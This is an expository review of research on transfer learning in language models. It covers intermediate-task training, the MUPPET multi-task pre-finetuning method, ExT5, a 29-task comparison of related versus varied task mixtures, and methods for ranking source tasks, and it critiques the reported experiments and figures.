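Training on one task may help with another when their answers have a similar form. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others without further fine-tuning. Training on programming problems raised its score on school mathematics problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on arithmetic raised it only to 13.4%. Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since worked solutions to the mathematics problems are closer in length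 to the programming solutions than to the short arithmetic answers.

One of the paper's tests is less useful. Training on product reviews with deliberately wrong labels led to about the same mathematics score as training on correct labels (4.0% compared with 3.3%). But both scores are well below the original model's 9.8%, so the comparison shows little about why training on another task helps. Elsewhere the paper reports 13.0% for a model trained on correctly labelled reviews from the same dataset.

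Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, separated the length of answers from their content. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a total. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's correct solutions. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%. Qwen often checked its work and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did.

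Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama briefly on example solutions that showed these habits. After the reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples of the same length made up of meaningless placeholders left it at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which means the benefit came from the habits. Because both stages used the same puzzle, the experiment did not test transfer to a different task.

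Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did test that in *Warm Up Before You Train*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on a larger model's long solutions to logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They did not filter out the wrong solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on at most 100 examples of a target task. The table gives the gain over the original model in percentage points.

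| Target | Target examples | Puzzles only | Target only | Puzzles, then target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100 | +10.2 | +14.0 | +20.7 |
| Programming | 50 | +15.3 | +24.3 | +29.3 |
| Physics questions | 100 | +9.8 | +10.0 | +15.9 |

The puzzles contain no mathematical theorems, programming or physics, so the gains must come from something more general than subject knowledge. A control experiment suggests that the style of reasoning matters. When Shrestha and colleagues used short solutions to the puzzles, without explicit checking and revision, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 43.8% to 11%. They did not report how that model performed after training on the target. They also ran the reinforcement learning only once for each pair of starting point and target, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

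The same habit helps on other tasks but was a disadvantage on history questions, an example of negative transfer. Training on 100 history questions raised the original model's score by 14.8 points, but the model that had started with puzzles gained only 10.8 in total. The original model learned to give very short answers, which suited questions that mainly require recall, while the puzzle-trained model kept reasoning at greater length.

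*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment that altered the reasoning in the training data and used only one training stage. Training the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematical solutions raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers still raised the average to 63.1%, but shuffling the reasoning steps in every solution eliminated the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%. As with premise-free HellaSwag, the training data could still help after losing much of its apparent content, provided it kept a useful structure for the model to learn.

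*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, from October 2026, compares training problems that share the target's solution method with ones that share its topic, across five models. The problems with a shared method transferred better with 150, 300 and 450 training examples, even though those with a shared topic are worded more like the target. The advantage grew with more data. The experiment used a single seed.

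These results favour a version of the skills explanation in which the skill is a procedure, but they do not show that reasoning tasks are always the best choice. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that, in models that process both images and text, basic perceptual tasks transferred better than more complex ones. Judging which of two points is nearer to the camera was among the most useful tasks.

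## About fifty tasks at once: MUPPET

A single intermediate task is hard to choose. Six of the 11 tasks that Pruksachatkun and colleagues tried lowered RoBERTa's average score. Aghajanyan and colleagues at Facebook proposed to avoid the choice by training on about fifty datasets together. They argued that if the tasks are varied enough, this middle stage should improve the encoder for most target tasks. They named the models MUPPET, a loose abbreviation of "massive multi-task representations with pre-finetuning".

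Earlier attempts to train on many tasks had given conflicting results. Multi-task training improved MT-DNN, a model built on BERT. T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, did no better with it than with ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. Both attempts used around a dozen datasets. Aghajanyan and colleagues suspected that this was too few, and that the usual ways of combining tasks let some dominate the others.

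### The datasets

| Task type | Datasets | Training examples | Members include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 26 | 2.9 million | MNLI, QQP, SST, RTE |
| Reading comprehension | 6 | 1.05 million | SQuAD, TriviaQA |
| Summarisation | 4 | 524,000 | News articles, US bills |
| Commonsense | 10 | 360,000 | HellaSwag, Cosmos QA |
| Total | 46 | 4.8 million | |

The commonsense group is better described as multiple choice, since it also contains school questions in science and mathematics. The mix includes the three best intermediate tasks from the 110-pair experiment (Cosmos QA, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), as well as QQP, which had lowered RoBERTa's average by 7.1 points when used alone.

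The appendix lists 47 entries, one more than the table. MNLI appears twice, one entry is a whole benchmark whose tasks also appear separately, and there are five summarisation datasets instead of the table's four. These slips barely change the size of the mix, but they make it harder to check which target tasks were new to the model.

### How one update works

Aghajanyan and colleagues started from two pre-trained models, each in a base and a large size. One was RoBERTa. The other was BART, which adds a decoder, a second network that writes text, to the encoder. Every update of the weights then took four steps:

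1. Each of 64 GPUs (the processors that do the training) drew a small batch of examples from one dataset.
2. It ran the batch through the shared encoder and the head for that kind of task, and computed the loss, a measure of the model's error.
3. It divided the loss by a fixed number that depends on the kind of task.
4. The system averaged the gradients from all 64 GPUs and changed the weights once.

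Each update therefore combines up to 64 draws from different datasets. Training continued until scores stopped improving, which took one to four days.

Each classification dataset has its own head because their labels differ. The commonsense datasets share one head, and the reading comprehension datasets share another. When Aghajanyan and colleagues gave each commonsense and reading comprehension dataset a separate head, the model overfitted severely. Summarisation needs no new head because BART's decoder already produces text. RoBERTa has no decoder, and the paper describes no other way for it to learn summarisation, so RoBERTa may have been pre-finetuned on fewer than 46 datasets.

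Large datasets supply most of the batches. Many researchers repeat small datasets more often to even out the mix, but Aghajanyan and colleagues saw unmanageable overfitting when they tried this, so they kept every dataset at its natural size. MNLI has about 393,000 of the 4.8 million examples, so it supplies about five of the 64 draws in a typical update. RTE has only 2,500 examples, so an RTE batch appears in about one update in 30. Anything the model learns about entailment during pre-finetuning therefore comes mostly from the larger datasets.

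### Dividing each loss by log n

The fixed number in the third step corrects for a difference in scale. For a classification task, the loss on one example is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that knows nothing and spreads its guesses evenly over n possible answers has p = 1/n, so its loss is −ln(1/n) = ln n. On a task with two answers this is 0.69. When the model writes a summary, it chooses each word piece from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and an even guess costs 10.8. The text-writing loss starts almost 16 times larger only because there are more ways to be wrong.

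If the system simply added the losses, summarisation would dominate the updates. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used

L_scaled = L / ln n,

which gives a uniform guess a loss of exactly 1 on every task.

| Kind of answer | n | Loss of a uniform guess | Weight given to the task, 1/ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 2 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Three classes | 3 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Four possible endings | 4 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
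| Next word piece | 50,000 | 10.8 | 0.09 |

Since n never changes for a given task, the method multiplies each task's gradient by a fixed weight, regardless of how well the model is doing. This matters for a model like BART, which can already generate text when pre-finetuning begins. If, to take an invented example, it gives the correct next word piece a probability of 13.5%, its loss is 2.0 and its scaled loss is only 0.18. A new two-class head that still gives both classes equal probability has a scaled loss of 1. The method equalises the losses of a model that gives every option equal probability, so it gives less weight to tasks partly learned in pre-training.

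Aghajanyan and colleagues tried several other ways of weighting the losses and found that this one worked best in early experiments. They published no figures for that comparison, so the paper doesn't show how much of MUPPET's performance depends on the weighting.

### The R3F penalty

Training BART this way was unstable until the researchers added a penalty called R3F. Mostly the same team had developed it a few months earlier for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) argued that during fine-tuning, an encoder's vectors keep the information that the current task needs but lose much of what would have been useful for other tasks.

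R3F discourages abrupt changes in what the model computes. For each example x, the method adds a tiny amount of random noise z to the vectors that represent the input, runs the model a second time, and compares the two sets of answer probabilities. The training loss becomes

L + λ · [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)],

where P holds the probabilities for the clean input, Q those for the noisy input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ P ln(P/Q) in one direction and Σ Q ln(Q/P) in the other, and it is zero when the two are identical. If the noise moved a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the bracket would equal about 0.08. The extra run makes each update about a third more expensive, and is cheaper than earlier methods that search for the most damaging noise.

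Aghajanyan and colleagues called the R3F penalty pivotal for BART but trained RoBERTa without it. The BART results therefore combine the effects of pre-finetuning and R3F, whereas the published scores for plain BART reflect neither.

### Results on tasks from the mix

After pre-finetuning, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one target task at a time, searching over learning rate and a few other settings. The table shows scores with and without pre-finetuning. All of these target tasks were also in the pre-finetuning data.

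| Target | Training examples | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 88.1 → 92.8 | 87.0 → 92.4 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.2 → 91.7 | 90.9 → 91.4 | 90.4 → 92.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,000 | 63.8 → 64.6 | 73.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 70.8 |
| BoolQ | 9,400 | 82.0 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 86.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,700 | 66.2 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 79.2 | 78.1 → 74.8 |
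| HellaSwag | 40,000 | 65.1 → 69.0 | 83.4 → 86.4 | 84.1 → 75.9 |
| SST | 67,000 | 94.8 → 96.7 | 96.4 → 97.4 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 94.7 → 94.9 | 94.9 → 94.6 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 91.9 → 91.9 | 92.2 → 92.2 | 92.5 → 92.7 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 87.6 → 88.1 | 90.2 → 90.8 | 89.9 → 89.9 |

Scores rose most on RTE, where the base model gained 9.1 points and almost caught up with the large model's baseline. On HellaSwag, the large RoBERTa scored 86.4, slightly above the 85.8 of an 11-billion-weight T5 about 30 times its size. The RTE and HellaSwag scores were the best published at the time.

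Aghajanyan and colleagues concluded that small datasets gain substantially and large ones modestly. The three largest targets fit this, with changes of at most 0.6 points. Among the other targets, dataset size predicts the gain poorly. The base RoBERTa gained only 0.8 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with 5,000 training examples, but 3.9 points on HellaSwag, which has eight times as many. The score on SQuAD, which has about 100,000 questions, rose from 82.6 to 86.6. Without RTE, the table would offer little support for the conclusion about size.

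RTE is also unusually likely to benefit from a middle stage. Choshen and colleagues later listed it among the five targets whose scores depended most on the starting model, and MNLI was the best single intermediate task for all three kinds of model they tried. MUPPET's mix contains MNLI, SNLI, several smaller entailment sets and RTE itself. The gain shows that RTE can benefit from MNLI even when the model also trains on 45 other datasets, which was not obvious in advance, but it doesn't show that those other datasets contributed much.

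BART did worse on all three commonsense targets, and its 8.2-point drop on HellaSwag is far larger than most of the gains. Aghajanyan and colleagues still wrote that pre-finetuning helped "across the board", and they did not explain the losses. The content of the commonsense data can't be the whole reason, because both sizes of RoBERTa improved on the same three tasks. The cause is probably how BART handles multiple choice or the settings used for it, but the paper has no experiment that tests these separately.

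A better fine-tuning method could also account for some of the improvements. In the 2020 paper, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the large RoBERTa with R3F and no middle stage. Its best runs scored 91.1 on MNLI, 92.4 on QQP and 91.6 on MRPC, all slightly above MUPPET. On RTE it scored between 88 and 89, well short of MUPPET's 92.8. The middle stage therefore improved RTE beyond what R3F achieved alone, but on the other three tasks a user could have had the same benefit from R3F without 64 GPUs.

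For summarisation with BART, the penalty may explain nearly all of the gain. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Summarisation dataset | Plain BART | BART with R3F only | BART with MUPPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 44.16 | 44.38 | 44.45 |
| Gigaword (headlines) | 39.29 | 40.45 | 40.40 |
| Reddit TIFU (forum posts) | 24.19 | 30.31 | 30.30 |

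MUPPET does no better on Reddit posts than BART with the same penalty. Its six-point rise there, which looks like one of its largest successes, is only over plain BART.

### Results on tasks outside the mix

Some of the gains on familiar tasks may come from keeping the heads trained in pre-finetuning, which Aghajanyan and colleagues found helpful for the commonsense and reading tasks and for small classification datasets. According to the Hugging Face model card *RoBERTa base model*, the public version of MUPPET lacks these heads, so it may score slightly lower than the published results on some datasets.

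A fairer test uses a task that the model has not been trained on. Aghajanyan and colleagues chose one news classification task and three grammatical analysis tasks. The news task, Hyperpartisan, is to classify whether an article is extremely one-sided. Chunking divides a sentence into phrases, parsing recovers its full tree structure, and tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on.

| Unseen target | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | BART |
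|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan | 84.2 → 85.8 | 90.4 → 92.5 | 85.1 → 87.2 |
| Chunking | 93.4 → 95.5 | 95.1 → 96.9 | 92.1 → 96.1 |
| Parsing | 95.1 → 94.5 | 94.5 → 95.7 | 91.1 → 94.5 |
| Tagging | 93.7 → 93.2 | 93.4 → 97.9 | 91.8 → 97.2 |

Ten of the 12 scores rose, but the base RoBERTa lost 0.6 points on parsing and 0.5 on tagging, which again contradicts the claim of consistent improvement. These grammatical tasks are the only ones here of a type not included in pre-finetuning, so they test most directly whether the encoder became more useful in general.

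The largest of these gains call for some caution. Without pre-finetuning, RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base on both parsing and tagging, which is unusual for a larger model trained on the same text. Its fine-tuning may have gone badly, in which case part of the 4.5-point gain on tagging comes from a weak baseline. Readers can't check this because the tables give only one number per result, with no spread across seeds.

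BART also improved on three unseen summarisation datasets, from 41.2 to 43.9 on scientific preprints, from 39.9 to 45.1 on medical papers and from 48.5 to 52.3 on patents. This brought it close to or above Pegasus, a model whose pre-training was designed for summarisation. Neither paper reports scores for BART with R3F alone on these datasets, and given the Reddit result, we can't assume that pre-finetuning produced the full gain.

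The last unseen target was ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote in three rounds to fool existing models. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and ANLI's own training data. Pre-finetuning raised accuracy from 53.7 to 56.9. Accuracy rose by 3.1 and 3.4 points on the first two rounds but fell from 44.4 to 44.2 on the third, where plain RoBERTa had scored lowest. Two other methods of the time, InfoBERT and ALUM, scored higher, at 58.3 and 57.7. When the researchers fine-tuned only on SNLI and MNLI, plain RoBERTa scored 31.1 and MUPPET 33.3, both about what guessing among three answers would give. Pre-finetuning had helped RoBERTa learn somewhat better from ANLI's training data, but had not enabled it to solve the examples without that data.

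### What other researchers measured

*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022), from a group at IBM, later compared MUPPET with simpler alternatives by fine-tuning the base RoBERTa from several starting points on 35 datasets. The group's own ordinary multi-task model, trained on those same datasets with one head each, beat plain RoBERTa by 1.62 points on average. MUPPET did better than that, and the group's new method did better still, with a gain of 2.33 points. The new method fine-tunes eight copies of the model, each on a different dataset, averages their weights, and repeats the process from the averaged model.

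Most of the ordinary multi-task model's average gain comes from three target tasks. Scores rose by 18.6 points on CB, 13.0 on COPA and 12.1 on RTE, which have 250, 400 and 2,500 training examples respectively. These three tasks account for 43.6 of the net 56.9 points gained over all 35 datasets. On 17 of the 35, the multi-task model scored below plain RoBERTa. Training on many tasks at once removes the need to choose among them, but it doesn't guarantee a gain on any particular target.

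A similar pattern appears in scores for a MUPPET model that someone had trained further on SQuAD. Hugging Face user eladven reports an average gain of 1.81 points over 36 datasets, including gains of 14.4 on CB and 13.3 on COPA, but a loss of 1.65 on CoLA. CoLA scores also fell in the earlier STILTs experiments, and the ordinary multi-task model lost a point on it. MUPPET's own table of GLUE results omits CoLA, although it was part of the pre-finetuning data.

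The IBM group also keeps a public ranking of starting models, *Welcome to model-recycling page* (Choshen, Venezian and colleagues), and had tested 2,685 models across the various architectures. The best starting point for the base RoBERTa is the weight-averaging model, which averages 78.47 over 36 targets, compared with 76.22 for the plain version. For the base version of DeBERTa-v3, a later encoder, the best starting model raised the average by only 1.7 points, from 79.04 to 80.73.

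Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared gains on seen and unseen datasets. They split their datasets into three groups and repeatedly trained on two of them, testing on all three each time. After full fine-tuning, their model improved about equally on seen and unseen datasets, which they attribute to a second pass over the same examples adding little. If MUPPET behaves the same way, this repetition does not badly inflate its results on seen tasks. The experiment doesn't remove the separate advantage of pre-finetuning on tasks closely related to the target, such as MNLI for RTE.

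### The critical point

The best-known claim about MUPPET concerns the number of tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of the base RoBERTa. Six used different numbers of datasets, spaced evenly between 10 and 40, and the seventh used all the datasets. Each larger collection included all the smaller ones. They then fine-tuned each version on RTE, BoolQ, RACE (a reading test from school exams), SQuAD and MNLI. All five were in the smallest collection, so that adding a target late could not cause a sudden jump in the results. The paper's text names the similarity task STS instead of RTE, but the chart shows RTE, and STS is not in the list of training data.

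RTE improved each time the collection grew. On the other four targets, pre-finetuning on fewer than about 15 datasets left the model worse than plain RoBERTa. Aghajanyan and colleagues found a critical point, between 10 and 25 datasets depending on the target, after which scores recovered, overtook the baseline and kept rising roughly linearly. They inferred that the T5 team saw no benefit from multi-task training because it used too few tasks.

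The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of datasets, because other things changed as the collection grew. Larger collections also had more examples, a different balance of task types and specific new datasets. The 110-pair experiment had already shown how much the choice of task matters. If a helpful dataset was added at the third step, the chart would show a critical point there. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the experiment with the datasets added in different random orders, but they used one order and did not publish it.

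Results with fewer tasks also conflict with a general rule that small mixtures do harm. Training on MNLI alone had slightly raised RoBERTa's average, and training on a mixture of the nine GLUE tasks had slightly raised BERT's. The finding is better read as describing one sequence of mixtures than as a threshold users should expect at 15 tasks.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw something similar with their weight-averaging method. They put 36 datasets in a random order and used the first four, the first eight, the first 16 and all 36. Eight datasets gave a worse starting point than four, while 16 and 36 gave much better ones. They consider this consistent with the critical point. The result is useful evidence because they used a different training method, but they too tried only one order. A later comparison with 29 tasks directly challenges the claim, and an experiment on emotion in speech only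 partly replicates it.

### Mixed batches

The second experiment on the method concerned step one of the update, in which each GPU draws from a dataset of its own. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained the base RoBERTa on 35 randomly chosen tasks in three ways:

- **One dataset after another.** The model finishes the first dataset before it starts on the second.
- **Single-dataset batches in random order.** The datasets alternate, but each update uses examples from only one of them.
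- **Mixed batches.** Each update averages gradients from many datasets.

They fine-tuned the three models on the same five targets as before. Mixed batches gave clearly better results than either alternative.

A familiar explanation for the first method's result is forgetting. In the 2020 paper, the team had trained RoBERTa on SST, then QNLI, QQP and RTE. After each task they froze the encoder, trained a new head for SST, and found that the SST score had dropped. With 35 datasets in a row, the last few would influence the final weights far more than the first.

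Random order removes that bias but leaves the updates erratic. One update might move the weights to suit film reviews, and the next might partly reverse it to suit entailment. Averaging gradients across GPUs reduces this variation. If 64 GPUs pick their datasets independently, the variation due to the choice of dataset is 1/√64, or an eighth, of what it would be if they all used the same one. Changes that help many tasks add up across the gradients, while those that help one task and hurt another largely cancel.

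This comparison is more convincing than the one on task count, because the three models trained on the same data and differed only in the order they saw it. It also suggests a second possible reason for the earlier failures with multi-task training, which is that some teams may have had enough tasks but mixed them badly. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks and the batching method together, so the paper does not show whether small collections of tasks still do harm under every batching scheme, or whether single-dataset batches become acceptable with enough tasks.

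### The claim about scarce labels

Aghajanyan and colleagues also claimed that pre-finetuned models need less data in fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned each of the seven versions from the critical-point experiment on nine portions of a target's training set, from 10% to 100%. The published charts cover two targets, QNLI and CoLA. Versions pre-finetuned on 34 or 40 datasets needed much less target data than plain RoBERTa to reach the same accuracy, while versions pre-finetuned on few datasets again did worse than plain RoBERTa.

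QNLI has 105,000 training examples, so its smallest portion has about 10,500, four times as many as the whole of RTE. For CoLA, 10% is about 850. Both are larger than the training sets in few-shot experiments, which typically have about 100 examples or fewer, so the finding concerns users with hundreds or thousands of labels.

It is also unclear whether the two target tasks were new to the model. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that none of the versions had trained on QNLI or CoLA, but both are in the paper's list of middle-stage datasets, and the main results table presents QNLI as a familiar task. The statement could be true of the six smaller versions, since even a collection of 40 leaves some datasets out, but not of the seventh, which used all of them, unless "all" excluded these two. The paper doesn't list which datasets each version used, so the question can't be settled. The authors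 base their conclusion on the curves for 34 and 40 datasets, which are at least compatible with their account.

Even if QNLI was left out, the model had already trained on much of its content, because QNLI is derived from SQuAD, which was in all seven versions. Each QNLI example pairs a SQuAD question with a sentence from the passage, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A model that has learned to find the answers to these questions has a large advantage on this task and would need fewer QNLI labels. CoLA is the better test of the two because the mix has no task so closely related to it.

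Later experiments at IBM support the general claim with smaller training sets, though they did not test MUPPET itself. Choshen and colleagues cut the training data for several targets to between 50 and 1,600 examples and found that the gain from an intermediate task shrank as the target's training data grew. For three targets, the intermediate task helped with few examples and hurt with more, but the harm then shrank towards zero as the number of examples increased further.

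Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained their weight-averaging model on 24 datasets and then fine-tuned it on 100 examples from each of 12 others, rotating the groups so that every dataset served as an unseen target. The average score was up to 6.7 points higher than plain RoBERTa's, about three times the 2.3-point gain with full training sets in their main experiment. This few-shot test used far fewer labels than MUPPET's smallest portions.

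## Many tasks or related tasks: the 29-task comparison and ways of choosing

The 110-pair experiment showed that the choice of intermediate task matters a great deal, but MUPPET's results suggested that choosing is unnecessary with enough tasks. In *Exploring the Role of Task Transferability in Large-Scale Multi-Task Learning*, Padmakumar, Lausen and colleagues (2022) compared these ideas by testing whether a small group of tasks related to the target can do as well as a large, varied mixture.

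### Three groups and seven mixtures

They sorted 29 training tasks by the form of the answer and called two tasks related if they fell in the same group:

- **Labelling words** (15 datasets, 225,000 examples), mostly named entity recognition.
- **Classification** (8 datasets from GLUE, 944,000 examples).
- **Extracting answers** from a passage, as in SQuAD (6 datasets, 436,000 examples).

Padmakumar and colleagues trained the base XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on each of seven mixtures of the three groups: each group alone, each pair, and all three. They then fine-tuned every resulting model on 12 new target tasks, four from each group, with five random seeds per target.

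They kept MUPPET's mixed batches but left out the R3F penalty. They also dropped the division of each loss by ln n because preliminary runs went better without it, though they give no figures. Their mixture has no text-generation task, so the losses needed less rescaling.

The table lists the mixtures by number of tasks and gives the average score on each group of targets.

| Middle stage | Tasks | Labelling targets | Classification targets | Question-answering targets | All targets |
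|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Question answering | 6 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Classification | 8 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Question answering, classification | 14 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Labelling | 15 | 80.8 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 64.5 |
| Labelling, question answering | 21 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Labelling, classification | 23 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
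| All three | 29 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 76.5 |

### Where the eight points come from

Training on all 29 tasks raised the average from 68.3 to 76.5. Question-answering targets gained 19.0 points, classification targets 4.9 and labelling targets only 0.6.

Three of the four question-answering targets are also closely related to the training data. The six training sets come from MRQA, a collection that includes SQuAD and Natural Questions (real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia). Adversarial SQuAD uses SQuAD questions and adds a misleading sentence to each passage. XQuAD-R also takes its questions from SQuAD, and QED takes them from Natural Questions. Scores on these three targets rose by 34.8, 16.6 and 38.5 points, respectively. The fourth target, SubjQA, asks about opinions in book reviews, and its score rose by only 2.0 points.

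The published averages for question answering do not match the individual scores in the same paper. Those scores average 52.3 for the baseline and 75.3 for the full mixture, a gain of 23.0 points instead of the published 19.0. By the individual scores, the three close relatives account for 79% of the total gain across the 12 targets, and the other nine targets gained 2.7 points on average. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on SQuAD will do better on a variant of SQuAD, but it provides much less evidence about tasks that differ more from the training tasks.

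Part of the gain in classification may come from steadier fine-tuning. On WiC, the baseline averaged 60.1 with a standard deviation of 7.5 between seeds, which suggests that some runs ended near the 50% expected from guessing. Pre-finetuning on all 29 tasks raised the average to 65.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 1.1. Across all 12 targets, the typical standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 0.9.

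### Related tasks alone, and the wrong tasks alone

Training only on question answering gave an average of 75.3 on the question-answering targets, almost the same as the 75.7 from training on all 29 tasks. On the labelling targets, training only on related tasks gave 80.8, the same as the full mixture. Only classification did noticeably better with the full mixture, scoring 73.0 against 71.4 with related tasks alone. More than two-thirds of that difference comes from CB and COPA, two targets with very small test sets.

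The smaller mixtures also take less time per pass. One pass through the question-answering data took 2,237 seconds on eight GPUs, and one pass through all the data took 4,884. Padmakumar and colleagues do not report how many passes each model needed, so the total time saved is unknown.

Pre-finetuning on a mismatched group of tasks lowered scores substantially. Training on labelling tasks alone reduced the question-answering average from 56.7 to 45.2 and the adversarial SQuAD score from 47.1 to 22.3. Training on classification alone reduced the labelling average from 80.1 to 72.4, mostly because the score on WNUT17, a set of unusual names in social media posts, dropped from 63.2 to 43.5.

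A model can often label a name by looking at the word and its neighbours, but it has to compare the passage with the question to extract an answer. Long training on labelling may weaken its ability to make that comparison, though the experiment did not test this explanation. The damage disappeared when the mixture also contained related tasks. A model trained on both labelling and question answering scored 75.5 on question answering, slightly above one trained on question answering alone.

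### What is left of the critical point

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that pre-finetuning on fewer than about 15 datasets usually hurt performance. In the 29-task comparison, six question-answering tasks raised the overall average by 4.1 points, while 15 labelling tasks lowered it by 3.8. The mixture of 23 tasks gave a lower average than the six question-answering tasks. These results don't fit any threshold in the number of tasks, so the critical point of about 15 datasets is not a general rule.

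The full mixture still has the best average, and Padmakumar and colleagues take this as support for large scale. But it is the only mixture that contains related tasks for all three groups of targets, so its lead could come from coverage alone. Adding unrelated tasks to the related group is a better test of scale. Adding 14 unrelated tasks lowered the labelling average by 0.1 points, adding 23 raised the question-answering average by 0.4, and adding 21 raised the classification average by 1.6. On this evidence, the extra tasks are useful mainly when the target isn't known in advance.

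MUPPET's small collections included the target tasks themselves, so a lack of related data can't explain why they left the model worse off on four of five targets. The two experiments differ in model, loss weighting and batch size, and neither paper isolates which of these matters.

### Mixing families of tasks

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) at Google studied the same problem with a larger collection of 107 labelled tasks and 18 million examples. They used T5, so no task needed its own head. Before training on the whole collection, they tried to find out which kinds of task train well together.

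They picked eight task families, including summarisation, entailment, commonsense and reading comprehension, with three datasets in each. They trained one model on every pair of families, with half of the examples from each family. The 28 pairs gave 56 results, one for each family in each pair. In 21 of the 56, the paired model did worse on the family than a model trained on the same amount of that family's data alone. When the single-family model was instead given the same total computation as the paired model, the paired model did worse in 38 of the 56.

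Summarisation lowered the other families' scores the most, by 6.9% on average. Commonsense tasks raised them by 4.7% and entailment by 4.3%. A pairing could also hurt only one of the two families. Closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without a passage to read, scored 20.0 alone and 7.8 when it shared a model with summarisation. Summarisation scored slightly higher in that model than it did alone.

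Aribandi and colleagues then used these results to choose the four most helpful task families, 48 tasks in total, and mixed them into T5's pre-training. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the model averaged 76.4. This was slightly above plain T5 (76.1), but below the models trained with a random choice of 55 tasks (77.0) and with all 107 tasks (79.9).

Part of this rise may come from training on the target tasks, because the collection includes SuperGLUE's own tasks. A random half of the collection contains about half of them, and the full set contains them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence for scale than it looks. The 48 tasks were also chosen to produce a generally useful model rather than to do well on SuperGLUE.

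These models saw the labelled tasks during pre-training, mixed with ordinary web text. Aribandi and colleagues also tested pre-finetuning, with all 107 tasks in a separate stage after pre-training, and the model scored 78.1 on SuperGLUE. That is better than using no labelled tasks but 1.8 points below mixing them in from the start, even though the pre-finetuned model had slightly more training in total. The researchers suspect that a separate stage makes the model forget some of its pre-training.

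### Ways to choose a source task in advance

If related tasks are nearly as good as all tasks, someone with a known target task needs a way to find the related ones. Trying every candidate takes a lot of compute, but several methods need less. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) divides these methods into those that compare two datasets, regardless of the model, and those that evaluate a particular trained model.

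**Dataset size.** Rank the candidates by number of training examples and take the largest.

**Text embeddings.** Run the texts of each dataset through an encoder and average the resulting vectors, so that one vector v stands for the whole dataset. Then rank the candidates by cosine similarity to the target,

cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁·v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The method needs no labels, only examples of the target's input text.

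**Task embeddings.** Train a model on each task and measure how much each weight matters to its answers. For weight θⱼ, the measure is the average over the examples of

(∂ ln p(y|x) / ∂θⱼ)²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input x. A large value means that a small change in that weight would change the answers a lot. The list of these values describes the task, and the candidates whose lists are most similar to the target's come first. Two datasets about the same subject can have very different task embeddings if they ask the model to do different things.

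**Short trial runs.** Take a model already trained on each candidate, fine-tune it briefly on the target, and rank the candidates by the scores.

### Ranking 42 candidates

Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *What to Pre-Train on?*, compared these methods on 42 source tasks and 11 target tasks, using the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They cut each target to at most 1,000 training examples. They froze the model and trained adapters, which are small layers added inside it.

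Poth and colleagues first trained all 462 pairs of source and target tasks to find out which sources helped. With RoBERTa, 243 pairs (53%) gained and 203 (44%) lost, and only five of the 11 targets improved on average. Training first on SNLI raised the RTE score from 65.6 to 76.4 but lowered the named entity recognition score from 85.7 to 32.3. The pre-trained weights were frozen, so such losses can't come from those weights forgetting, which Poth and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. The SNLI adapter must have been such a bad starting point that training on 1,000 examples could not fix it.

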